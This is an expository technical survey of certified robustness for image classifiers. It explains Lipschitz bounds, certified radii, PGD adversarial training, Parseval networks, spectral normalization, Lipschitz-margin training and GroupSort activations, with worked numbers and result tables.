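# 1-Lipschitz neural networks and adversarial training as two routes to robust classifiers

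## Lipschitz constants, certified radii and adversarial training

A neural network classifier computes one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Networks that classify ordinary photographs accurately can fail when someone deliberately alters a photograph very slightly. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. They call a classifier robust at an input if no sufficiently small change to that input alters the prediction.

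This comparison concerns two main ways to make a classifier robust, both of which go back to a 2013 paper. One is to build the network from layers that cannot amplify a change in their input, so the network's scores never move further than its input does. Such a network is 1-Lipschitz, and the gap between its top two scores gives a proven safe distance around each input. The other is adversarial training, in which engineers train an ordinary network on inputs that an attack has altered, then measure its robustness by attacking it again.

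### Adversarial examples and a first explanation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the network assign the wrong label to x + r while keeping x + r a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a standard optimiser, L-BFGS, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss on the wrong label.

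They found a perturbation for every sample they tried, and the changes were hard to see. The networks included small classifiers of handwritten digits and AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier at the time. Random noise did far less damage. A network still classified 51% of digits correctly under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, which made them hardly readable, while adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 brought its accuracy to zero. Some of the examples also fooled networks with other architectures or other training images, which suggested that the problem was not specific to one training run. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the field by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), credits Biggio and colleagues with independently showing that small malicious changes can evade support vector machines and neural networks.

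Szegedy and colleagues also offered a partial explanation. For each layer of AlexNet, they computed an upper bound on how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. The eight bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11. Because the layers are applied in sequence, the bounds multiply, which gives an upper bound of about 793,000 for the whole network.

### The Lipschitz constant and the composition bound

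The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. The bars stand for the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length, here and wherever the text names no other norm. For a network with the usual layers, L equals the largest stretching factor that the matrix of partial derivatives reaches anywhere in the input space.

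The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer Wx + b is the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm, which is the most that W can stretch any vector. The bias b has no effect because it cancels when one output is subtracted from another. Programs estimate the spectral norm by power iteration, in which they repeatedly multiply a random vector by WᵀW and rescale it until it settles on the direction that W stretches most. Activation functions have fixed constants. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax, correcting earlier papers that put both at 1.

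A network F that applies layers f_1 to f_K in turn then obeys the composition bound:

Lip(F) ≤ ∏ Lip(f_k).

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, because a change of length d in the input becomes a change of at most Lip(f_1)·d after the first layer, at most Lip(f_2)·Lip(f_1)·d after the second, and so on. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, whatever its depth, and almost all the networks in this field rely on this.

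For an ordinary network, the product of the layers' spectral norms is a valid bound on the Lipschitz constant but too loose to be of much use, because each layer reaches its spectral norm only along particular directions. For example, suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 4 and the other by 1/4, and the second layer does the reverse, with a ReLU in between. Each layer has spectral norm 4, so the bound is 16, but the second layer reverses the first layer's scaling and the true constant is 1.

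Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, worked out how much this misalignment can matter. The product equals the true constant only if every activation layer carries the most-stretched output direction of one matrix onto the most-stretched input direction of the next. If those directions are random and each matrix has one dominant singular value, the best alignment a ReLU-type activation can achieve tends to 1/π in high dimension. The product is then too large by a factor of about π for each activation layer, or roughly 100 for a network with five linear layers. That is an idealised case, but their measurements on trained networks with two-dimensional inputs, where a grid search can approximate the true constant, go the same way:

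| Layers | Product of spectral norms | Grid search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248.2 | 17.1 |

Their refined bound lowered the ten-layer figure to about 2,463, still far above 17.1. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, even for two layers.

The product bound is also loose in how it treats activations. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the bound holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation and does not use the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. The practical effect appears in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024), which compares networks of different sizes. The product bound did not meaningfully decrease as the networks grew, whereas a lower estimate of the constant, based on derivatives at particular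 inputs, fell as robust accuracy rose in two of the architectures.

AlexNet's Lipschitz bound of 793,000 is weak evidence that the network is fragile. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist. They suggested penalising the bounds during training, an idea later used in Parseval networks (2017).

### From the margin to a certified radius

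How small the bound must be depends on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the relation that the field now uses in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*.

Let y be the correct class, j any rival, and δ a perturbation of the input. The scores form a vector F(x), and the Lipschitz condition limits the length of the change in that vector to L·‖δ‖. An attacker who wants j to overtake y must close the gap F_y − F_j. The cheapest way is to lower F_y and raise F_j by equal amounts. If each moves by a, the score vector has moved by √(a² + a²) = √2·a, so a can be at most L·‖δ‖/√2. The gap shrinks by 2a, which is at most √2·L·‖δ‖. This holds for every rival at once, and the prediction therefore cannot change as long as ‖δ‖ stays below

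radius = margin / (√2 · L).

The factor of √2 arises because L·‖δ‖ bounds the change in the two scores jointly. If each score could change by L·‖δ‖ independently, the divisor would be 2L and the certified radius would be smaller. When the sign of a single score decides between two classes, only one score can change, so the divisor is L.

If a network has L = 1 and its margin on an image is 0.45, the certified radius is 0.45/1.414 = 0.318. Papers usually state perturbation sizes as multiples of 1/255, because ordinary images store each colour value as one of 256 levels, which are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before the network receives them. The image is certified at 72/255 (0.282) but not at 108/255 (0.424), which would require a margin of at least 0.599. A perturbation of size 108/255 may or may not change the prediction.

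A change of length 72/255 can shift a single colour value by 72 levels, or all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image by about 1.3 levels each. With a Lipschitz bound of 793,000 instead of 1, even a margin of 20 would give a radius of only 0.000018, less than a hundredth of one level in one colour value.

The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to L. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both by ten and leaves the radius unchanged, so designers can fix L at 1 and concentrate on the margin. At test time the correct class is unknown, so the program uses the gap between the top two scores, which it can compute from one forward pass.

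A better estimate of L would not by itself make ordinary networks robust. Brau and colleagues observe that normal training never pushes the decision boundary away from the data, so a tighter bound may only measure more exactly how close the boundary is. Training can change both the tightness of the bound and the distance to the boundary. On one convolutional network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their bound was 39.9 times the true constant after normal training and 1.42 times after training that required a margin proportional to the bound. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02.

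### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training. As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy recalled in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), this was impractical at the time, because every example required an expensive constrained optimisation. The form that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the aim as

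min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, S for the set of allowed perturbations, and E for the average over images x with labels y. The attacker looks for the perturbation that increases the loss most (the inner maximum), and training chooses weights that keep the average loss low even under that perturbation (the outer minimum).

For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point in the allowed region and repeats the update

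x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇ loss) ).

The attack takes the gradient ∇ with respect to the image, holding the weights fixed. The sign of the gradient gives the direction in which each colour value should move to raise the loss, and the attack moves every value by α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each value could move by at most 8 levels, and α was 2. Suppose a value is 100 in the original image and the random start puts it at 105. If the gradient is positive for the next two steps, the first step raises the value to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection reduces to 108.

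This version limits the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ norm). To attack within an ℓ2 distance, PGD steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to length α, and shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it exceeds that length.

After seven such steps, the trainer updates the weights on the perturbed image as if it were a normal one. Each update takes about eight forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure when the loss is smooth and the attack finds a true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neither condition holds here, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their runs.

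The second condition matters more. The loss, as a function of the image, has many separate peaks, and PGD climbs whichever one is near its starting point. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the peaks were far apart but had very similar heights. They therefore conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. The experiment is good evidence about typical peaks, but they conceded that it does not rule out isolated, much higher ones.

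If the inner maximum were computed exactly and the resulting loss were small enough, adversarial training would guarantee robustness on the images it covered. PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the worst case can still be high when the training loss is low. A Lipschitz certificate errs in the other direction, because it overestimates how far the scores can move.

On CIFAR-10, measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. One adversarially trained network had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images, 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training, so adversarial training also lowered accuracy on those images. Later work raised these figures considerably but still measured robustness by attacking the networks.

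### Certified and empirical robust accuracy

True robust accuracy at a given ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation of size up to ε. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers bound it from below and above.

Certified robust accuracy, or CRA, is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Empirical robust accuracy is the share still classified correctly after a given attack of size ε. The usual attack for this purpose is now AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks that spares each author the choice of how hard to attack their own model. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, set out the relation between the measures:

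CRA ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy because certification can fail on safe inputs, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound because an attack can miss adversarial perturbations. If 60 of 100 test images are correctly classified and certified, and 75 survive AutoAttack, robust accuracy is between 60% and 75%, with the status of 15 images unknown. Both bounds are available for a 1-Lipschitz network. For an adversarially trained network, the attack still gives an upper bound, but the composition bound is usually too loose to certify a robust accuracy much above zero.

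The two figures can be compared only if they refer to the same norm and the same ε. The 45.8% above is for changes of up to 8 levels in every colour value. These can add up to an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, six times the 72/255 of the worked example, so comparing it with a CRA at 72/255 would be meaningless.

Brau and colleagues stress that certifiability and robustness are separate properties. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because a formula gives an input's exact distance from the decision boundary, but the classifier is still fragile if that distance is tiny. An adversarially trained network may be very hard to fool yet impractical to certify.

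Other kinds of networks can also be certified. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. This gives a certified radius that holds with high probability, but it requires many forward passes. Formal verification encodes a trained network and the allowed perturbations as constraints for a solver. Solving this problem exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so current tools mostly solve a relaxed version.

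These certificates do not show that a prediction is correct. If a network labels a cat as a dog with a certified radius of 0.318, it also labels every image within that distance as a dog. CRA excludes such errors only because the test set includes the correct labels, which are not available when the network is in use.

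## Parseval networks and the first soft constraints, 2017–2018

Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising the Lipschitz bounds of a network's layers but did not try it. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) developed and tested a way to do so, which pulls every hidden layer towards a Lipschitz constant of 1 during training. The constraint is soft because it competes with the classification loss and nothing guarantees that a layer reaches the target.

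### Why a small constant should help

Cisse and colleagues started from the worst-case loss that adversarial training tries to minimise. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is itself a Lipschitz function of the scores, with a constant of at most √2. A perturbation of length ε moves the scores of a network with constant L by at most L·ε, which changes the loss by at most √2·L·ε. Averaged over the data, this gives

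adversarial loss ≤ ordinary loss + √2 · L · ε.

With L = 1 and ε = 72/255, an attacker can raise the loss by at most 0.40. Replacing L with AlexNet's bound of 793,000 raises this limit to about 317,000, which is too large to guarantee any robustness.

Adversarial training lowers an estimate of the left-hand side by searching for bad perturbations of the training images. A Lipschitz constraint lowers the last term on the right for every input, without any search. Cisse and colleagues added that L appears in a known bound on the gap between training loss and test loss, so a small L might improve ordinary accuracy too. That bound contains a term that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so for images it serves more as motivation than as a usable estimate.

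### The penalty and its one-step update

The simplest way to hold a layer's spectral norm at 1 is to make the rows of its weight matrix W orthonormal, meaning that each row has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. Mathematicians call such a set of rows a Parseval tight frame, hence the name of the method. Cisse and colleagues measured the departure from this state with the penalty

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

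where I is the identity matrix, the bars here denote the square root of the sum of squared entries, and β sets the strength. For a square matrix the penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. For a matrix with fewer rows than columns it cannot reach zero, but it is smallest when the rows are orthonormal.

Minimising the penalty completely after every training step would keep W orthogonal. It would also be expensive, and it could carry the weights far from where the classification loss had just put them. Cisse and colleagues therefore took one small step down the penalty after each ordinary update:

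W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This needs only matrix multiplications. It leaves the directions that W stretches as they are and changes each singular value s separately:

s ← s + β·s·(1 − s²).

A value below 1 grows, a value slightly above 1 shrinks, and a value of exactly 1 stays put.

Brau and colleagues point out that with β = 1/2 this update is the Björck–Bowie iteration, an established algorithm for finding an orthogonal matrix close to a given one. Starting from a singular value of 0.6, it gives 0.79, 0.94 and 0.99 in three steps, and the remaining error shrinks by a larger factor each time. A singular value of zero stays at zero. A large one can diverge (3 becomes −9 in a single step), so programs first rescale W so that its spectral norm is at most 1.

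The Parseval experiments used far smaller values of β, 0.0003 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.0001 for house numbers. At β = 0.0003, one step raises a singular value of 0.6 to about 0.6001. If nothing else changed the weights, reaching 0.99 would take roughly 7,500 steps, or 19 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set at the batch size used. Training lasted 200 passes, long enough for these small steps to add up, but the classification loss also changed the weights at every step, so each singular value settles where the two effects balance.

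Cisse and colleagues plotted the singular values of their trained layers and found them tightly clustered near 1, while ordinary training produced a wide spread and weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) left many of them near zero. But small excesses over 1 multiply across layers. If 28 successive layers each have a spectral norm of 1.05, the bound on their combined Lipschitz constant is 3.9, and the certified radius for a given margin is about a quarter of what a constant of 1 would give. One could compute this product after training and use it for certification, but Cisse and colleagues did not do so and reported no certified radii.

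Even the one-step update takes a lot of computation for large fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. "Parseval Networks" reduces the computation by applying the update to a random subset of rows, drawn afresh each time. Computation grows with the square of the number of rows, so updating 30% of them, as the paper does, takes about 9% of the computation of a full update. Uniform sampling is reasonable because the rows of a nearly orthogonal matrix contribute almost equally to the penalty.

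### Convolutions and residual sums

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. To treat the layer as a matrix, Cisse and colleagues cut the input into overlapping patches and multiplied each patch by the same matrix W. In one dimension, with a kernel of width 2k + 1, each input value appears in up to 2k + 1 patches, so cutting the input into patches can multiply its Euclidean norm by up to √(2k + 1). They kept the rows of W orthonormal and divided the output by that factor. For a 3-by-3 kernel on an image, each value appears in up to nine patches, so the divisor is 3.

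This makes the bound valid but often loose. For example, a convolution whose kernel copies the centre pixel of each patch and ignores the other eight already has Lipschitz constant 1. The division reduces this to 1/3, so the layer needlessly shrinks every signal threefold. An orthogonal kernel matrix does not guarantee an orthogonal convolution, and methods for constructing exactly orthogonal convolutions arrived in 2019.

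Residual networks pose a further problem because each block adds its input x to a transformed version f(x), and the Lipschitz constants of the two terms add too. If both are 1, the sum can have constant 2, and twelve such blocks in a row can have 4,096. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average, a₁x + a₂f(x), whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so its constant is at most 1 if f's is. The weights are learned, and after each update the training algorithm moves them to the nearest permitted pair. It subtracts the same amount from both and sets any negative result to zero, choosing the amount so that the total is 1. For example, 0.8 and 0.5 would become 0.65 and 0.35.

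### Results against a one-step attack

Cisse and colleagues trained wide residual networks, which are shallower and wider than standard residual networks. They used 28 layers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 16 layers for SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method, which is in effect a single step of PGD with no random start that makes the whole permitted change at once. For comparison, they also trained on attacked images for the two CIFAR datasets, but not for SVHN, replacing half of each batch with examples from the same one-step method.

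The table gives accuracy in per cent. Attack size is the L2 norm of the perturbation as a share of the L2 norm of the image, converted from the signal-to-noise ratios in the paper.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered | 0.3% | 1% | 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.63 | 90.16 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.28 | 93.03 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 95.49 | 91.17 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
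| CIFAR-10, both | 96.08 | 92.51 | 86.89 | 84.53 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.70 | 65.76 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.72 | 72.43 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 79.23 | 67.06 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
| CIFAR-100, both | 80.19 | 73.41 | 58.86 | 39.56 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 98.38 | 97.04 | 92.71 | 88.11 |
| SVHN, Parseval | 98.13 | 97.86 | 93.55 | 88.47 |

Parseval training beat ordinary training under every attack in the table, by up to 10.8 points on CIFAR-100. It did better than adversarial training against the smallest perturbations but much worse against the largest. Cisse and colleagues concluded that the constraint protects against small changes to an image and adversarial training helps against larger ones, so combining them improves robustness to strong attacks. Their results only partly support this. On CIFAR-10 with 2.2% perturbations, the combination was no better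 than adversarial training alone, and on CIFAR-100 it was 12 points worse.

The weighted averages also mattered. With ordinary residual sums in their place, networks trained with the orthogonality penalty had lower accuracy under 2.2% perturbations than ordinarily trained networks on both CIFAR datasets.

Parseval training raised accuracy on unaltered images by about 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100. The paper claims a gain on all the datasets, but its SVHN figures show a small loss. *Laplacian Networks* (Lassance, Gripon and Ortega, 2018) reproduced the CIFAR-10 gain with a separate implementation, using an 18-layer residual network trained from ten random starts. It also introduced a penalty that limits how abruptly a layer changes the distances between images of different classes, and the networks that combined this penalty with Parseval training were the most robust in its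 attack tests.

The robustness figures are harder to trust. The accuracies above are valid upper bounds, but a failed one-step attack shows only that one point in the allowed region is safe. The attack follows the gradient at the original image, and if the loss surface bends, that direction soon stops being a good one. The network of Mądry and colleagues described earlier lost about ten percentage points of accuracy when the attack went from one step to twenty. A defence can also make one step less informative without moving the decision boundary, in which case a better attack may even reverse the ranking of two networks. Networks trained on one-step examples have a particular advantage in a one-step test.

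The Parseval constraint is also mismatched to the sign attack, because it limits changes in ℓ2 length while the attack is built for the ℓ∞ norm. Cisse and colleagues noted that their analysis extends to ℓ∞ if the absolute values in each row of a weight matrix sum to at most 1, but they had not tried this.

Tsuzuku and colleagues repeated the SVHN experiment with the same architecture and a stronger attack. They ran 100 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a perturbation of small ℓ2 length. Only the weight decay and Parseval columns are relevant here; the next two parts cover spectral norm regularization and Lipschitz-margin training.

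| ℓ2 length of perturbation | Weight decay | Parseval | Spectral norm regularization | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.31 | 98.30 | 98.27 | 96.38 |
| 0.2 | 72.38 | 71.35 | 73.66 | 86.90 |
| 0.5 | 20.98 | 17.92 | 20.35 | 55.11 |
| 1.0 | 2.02 | 0.94 | 1.39 | 17.69 |

The Parseval network lost its advantage under the Carlini–Wagner attack. If an image's colour values are around half their maximum, its ℓ2 length is about 28, so a perturbation of 0.5 is roughly 1.8% of it. The Parseval network kept 88% accuracy against a one-step sign attack of 2.2%, but only 18% against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Part of the difference arises because the sign attack spreads its change evenly over the image, while the Carlini–Wagner attack can concentrate it where it does most damage. The Carlini–Wagner attack is still a fair test of a method meant to give ℓ2 robustness.

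### Spectral normalization

A linear layer has Lipschitz constant 1 whenever its largest singular value is 1, so its rows need not be orthonormal. In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, Yoshida and Miyato (2017) penalised only the largest singular value, adding (λ/2)·σ(W)² to the loss for each layer, where σ(W) is that value, also called the spectral norm, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Weight decay penalises the sum of all the squared singular values and so shrinks the layer in every direction.

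They aimed to improve accuracy on new images. They argued that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to small changes around its training images, while limiting the weights does so around test images as well. With very large batches, which tend to harm accuracy, one network reached 69.7% on CIFAR-100 with their penalty, 67.1% with weight decay and 64.9% with a simple form of adversarial training.

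Computing all the singular values at every step would be slow, so Yoshida and Miyato used power iteration to estimate the largest one. If a matrix W doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged, and the starting vector has equal parts of both, each multiplication by WᵀW multiplies the first part by 4, so the ratio between the parts goes from 1 to 4 to 16. The stretch measured along the vector goes from 1.58 to 1.96 to 1.997, approaching the largest singular value, 2, from below. The underestimate becomes a concern when a certificate depends on it. Weights change little from one training step to the next, so Yoshida and Miyato kept the vector between steps and found that one iteration per step was enough.

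Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, turned the penalty into a normalization. The layer no longer applies W itself but

W / σ(W),

which has spectral norm 1 by definition. Training still updates W freely, and the gradient passes through the division, so each update takes the rescaling into account. Because σ(W) is an estimate, the measured norms floated between about 1 and 1.05.

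Miyato and colleagues designed spectral normalization to stabilize the training of generative adversarial networks, not to make classifiers robust. In these networks, one network produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant stabilizes the training of both. For convolutions, Miyato and colleagues normalized the kernel reshaped into a matrix, which ignores the overlap between patches. The layer's Lipschitz constant can therefore exceed 1, reaching up to 3 for a 3-by-3 kernel. This matters little for stable training, but a robustness certificate would have to include the extra factor.

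If a layer has singular values 4, 2 and 1, spectral normalization turns them into 1, 0.5 and 0.25, while the Parseval penalty pulls all three towards 1. Miyato and colleagues argued that flattening the values forces a network to use features it should discard. When they widened the discriminator's last feature layer, the quality of the generated images fell with an orthogonality penalty but not with spectral normalization. Tsuzuku and colleagues raised the same objection to Parseval networks and added that unnecessary features may be a cause of adversarial examples. The experiment was on image generation, and neither paper tested the claim directly for robust classifiers. Singular values below 1 also cause a problem in deep 1-Lipschitz networks, because they shrink the gradient during backpropagation. The work of 2019 started from this problem.

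### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues had two objections that were more basic. One concerns batch normalization, a standard layer that subtracts a running mean from each channel, divides by the running standard deviation and multiplies by a learned factor γ. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of |γ| to the standard deviation in any channel. If a constraint on the preceding convolution shrinks its outputs tenfold, the standard deviation also shrinks tenfold, and the normalization scales the outputs back up by ten. The Parseval experiments and those of Yoshida and Miyato both used batch normalization without constraining it. Limiting the weights therefore did not limit the network's Lipschitz constant, which may explain why neither method helped in the SVHN test.

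The other objection, which applies even when the constraint holds exactly, is that a small L is not evidence of robustness on its own. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 lowers L without changing any predictions. It makes the term √2·L·ε in the bound on the adversarial loss almost vanish, but raises the ordinary loss towards that of a random guess. Training with a loss that leaves out L does not reward a larger margin relative to L.

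Their alternative, Lipschitz-margin training, builds the certification condition into the loss. The user chooses a radius c. At each training step, the program computes an upper bound L on the current network's Lipschitz constant, adds √2·c·L to the score of every class except the correct one, and applies the usual loss to the altered scores. The correct class still has the highest score only if its original margin exceeds √2·c·L, which is the condition for a certified radius above c.

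Suppose the correct class scores 5, the highest-scoring wrong class scores 3, and L is 10. With c = 0.1, the program adds 1.41 to the wrong class's score, raising it to 4.41, which is still below 5. With c = 0.2, it adds 2.83, raising the score to 5.83, and the loss treats the image as misclassified. Training can correct this by widening the margin or lowering L, but not by rescaling all the scores.

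The method needs a differentiable bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues computed one with a version of power iteration that works on any linear operation, using automatic differentiation in place of an explicit transposed matrix. They could therefore treat a convolution and the batch normalization after it as a single layer, which accounts for the normalization and gives a tighter bound than multiplying two separate constants. The extra computation is about the same as adding one image to each batch. They kept training stable by starting c small and increasing it over the first five passes through the data, and by reducing the added amount for images with small margins and omitting it for misclassified ones.

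The choice of c involves a trade-off between accuracy and stability. If c is extremely large, the best solution is a network that gives every image the same scores, which is perfectly stable but cannot tell images apart. On SVHN, even c = 0.01 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about two points compared with weight decay, but it raised accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack at length 0.5 from 21% to 55%.

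The certified radii were much smaller than 0.2, the attack size that 87% of the test images survived. More than half of the images had a certified radius above 0.029, or about 7/255. The attack may have missed some adversarial examples, which would explain part of the gap, but the product bound for a 16-layer network was probably still very loose, even after training had tightened it. Tsuzuku and colleagues replaced some of the convolutions with a combination with a better bound and raised c to 0.1. The median certified radius rose above 0.08, or about 20/255, but accuracy on unaltered images dropped to 86%.

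## Gradient attenuation, GroupSort and orthogonal convolutions, 2019

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the designer knows this before training starts. The bound is useful only if the network's scores can change at close to the permitted rate. Early networks built this way fell well short of that rate and could not learn some very simple functions.

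Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, identified the cause as gradients that shrink from layer to layer, and designed fully connected networks that avoid this. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, extended the design to convolutional networks. Both papers appeared at conferences in 2019.

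### Why ReLU wastes the permitted slope

Backpropagation computes the gradient of a score with respect to the image by working back from the score through the layers, multiplying by the transpose of each weight matrix and the slope of each activation. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, no step can lengthen the gradient, so later steps cannot restore any length it loses. Li and colleagues call this gradient norm attenuation. For example, a gradient that keeps 90% of its length at each layer has 12% left after 20 layers.

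ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs, so it sets the corresponding entries of the gradient to zero. If half the units in each layer have negative inputs and all entries of the gradient are equally large, each ReLU layer divides the gradient's length by √2, and ten layers divide it by 32. Weight matrices with singular values below 1 can also shorten the gradient, and spectral normalization doesn't prevent this because it limits only the largest singular value.

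Gradient attenuation makes certificates smaller. Brau and colleagues point out that the true distance to the decision boundary, as a function of the image, has slope 1 almost everywhere. If the score of a two-class network rises with a slope of only 1/4 away from the boundary, an image at distance 1 has a score of 0.25 and a certified radius of 0.25. The certificate is valid but covers only a quarter of the safe distance.

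Anil and colleagues considered networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and activations that are elementwise, non-decreasing and 1-Lipschitz. They proved that if the gradient of such a network has norm 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. ReLU meets the conditions on activations, so a ReLU network with these weight constraints can avoid gradient attenuation only by being linear.

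The proof starts at the last layer, whose weights form a single row of length at most 1. Going back through the activations multiplies each weight by a slope between 0 and 1. The earlier layers cannot lengthen the result, so it must still have length 1 for the network's gradient to have length 1. Every unit with a nonzero weight must therefore have slope 1, which means its activation at most adds a constant. The last two linear layers then merge into one, and the same argument applies to the layer before, until the whole network is a single linear map.

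The absolute value function |x| has a gradient of length 1 everywhere except at zero, but it is not linear, so no network of this kind can represent it. An ordinary ReLU network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two weight matrices that each have spectral norm √2. Dividing both by √2 satisfies the constraint but halves the output to |x|/2. The theorem applies to plain stacks of layers, not to residual networks. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) gives a density result for 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU.

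Trained networks show the same conflict between slope and nonlinearity. Anil and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and allowed them a Lipschitz constant of up to 10. On the training images, the ReLU network reached only about 8, while a network with their new activation came close to 10. Without a constraint, almost no ReLU unit was positive on more than 40% of the images. Under the tightest constraint, about 10% of the units were positive on every image, so they added no nonlinearity. Anil and colleagues said they did not know how much this reduced the range of functions the network could represent.

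### GroupSort and MaxMin

The GroupSort activation, which replaces ReLU, divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin or MinMax and is equivalent to an activation that Chernodub and Nowicki proposed in 2016.

For example, MaxMin turns the values (3, −1, 0.5, 2) into (3, −1, 2, 0.5). The first pair is already in order, so MaxMin swaps only the second. If the gradient arriving from the next layer is (1, 2, 2, 4), which has length 5, MaxMin swaps the same pair and passes back (1, 2, 4, 2), which also has length 5. ReLU would set the second entry of the gradient to zero, because the second input, −1, is negative, reducing the length to 4.58.

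GroupSort only reorders values at any given input, so it preserves the length of every gradient. It is still nonlinear because the order depends on the input. The theorem does not apply to it because each output depends on several units.

A network with MaxMin activation and two weight matrices of spectral norm 1 can represent the absolute value exactly. The first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin puts the larger value first, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. For x = −3, the pair is (−2.12, 2.12), sorting gives (2.12, −2.12), and the output is 4.24/1.41 = 3.

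The linear layers must also preserve the gradient. Anil and colleagues proved that if a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, each weight matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function, so requiring orthogonal layers does not rule out any of these functions. When a layer has more outputs than inputs, its transpose still removes some gradient directions, but in the networks of Li and colleagues this usually happened only in the first layer.

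To keep the matrices orthogonal, Anil and colleagues applied the Björck–Bowie iteration every time the network used them, instead of adjusting them slightly after each update as Parseval networks do. Two or three iterations per use were enough during training, with 15 or more at the end to enforce the constraint tightly. The finished network stores the orthogonal matrices, so the method adds no computation at test time.

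They measured the effect with the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions P and Q, which is

W(P, Q) = max over 1-Lipschitz f of ( E_P[f] − E_Q[f] ).

Any 1-Lipschitz network used as f gives a lower bound on the distance. The best f has slope 1 almost everywhere, so a network whose slope falls below 1 gives a low estimate. In one test, P was a single point and Q was a sphere of radius 1 around it, so the true distance was 1. The best f in this case is a cone, the many-dimensional version of the absolute value.

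| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

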